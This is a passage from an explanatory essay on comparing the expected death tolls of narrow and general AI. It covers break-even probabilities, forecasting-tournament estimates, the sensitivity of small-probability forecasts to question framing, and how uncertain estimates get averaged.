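| The period is ten years | 0.0125% | 1 in 8,000 |
| The catastrophe kills 8 million | 0.625% | 1 in 160 |
| The catastrophe kills 8 billion | 0.000625% | 1 in 160,000 |

The length of the period matters less than it seems, because the catastrophe is also more likely to happen over a longer period. Each of the other two inputs can change the answer a hundredfold.

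With the original inputs, both tournament groups' forecasts were above the break-even point. The superforecasters' 0.01 per cent implies 80,000 expected deaths from general AI and the experts' 0.35 per cent implies 2.8 million, compared with 50,000 from narrow systems. If narrow systems instead killed 100,000 people a year, they would be the larger risk under the superforecasters' forecast, but general AI would still be the larger risk under the experts' forecast.

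The formula sets the risk of catastrophe from narrow systems at zero, which the missile warnings make doubtful. If faulty warning software added a 1-in-10,000 chance of a nuclear war that killed 800 million people, the break-even probability for general systems would rise to 0.01625 per cent, or about 1 in 6,200. The formula also leaves out false debts, lost privacy and every other harm short of death, and it gives no extra weight to extinction for the loss of future generations.

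A deeper objection is that nobody knows such small probabilities well enough to multiply them. How a question is asked can change the answers enormously. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median was about 2 per cent. When it asked for odds instead and gave examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 30 million. These answers can't both be useful, and they fall on opposite sides of every break-even point in the table.

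Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Someone who gives equal weight to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million gets an average of about 1 in 2,000, which is almost entirely due to the higher figure, even if that figure has no better support. Defenders of the calculation answer that ignorance is no reason to treat the risk as zero, and that 1 in 16,000 is not absurdly small. American regulators aim for less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that a nuclear reactor's core will be damaged. But engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and no comparable data exist for a general system that kills a tenth of humanity.
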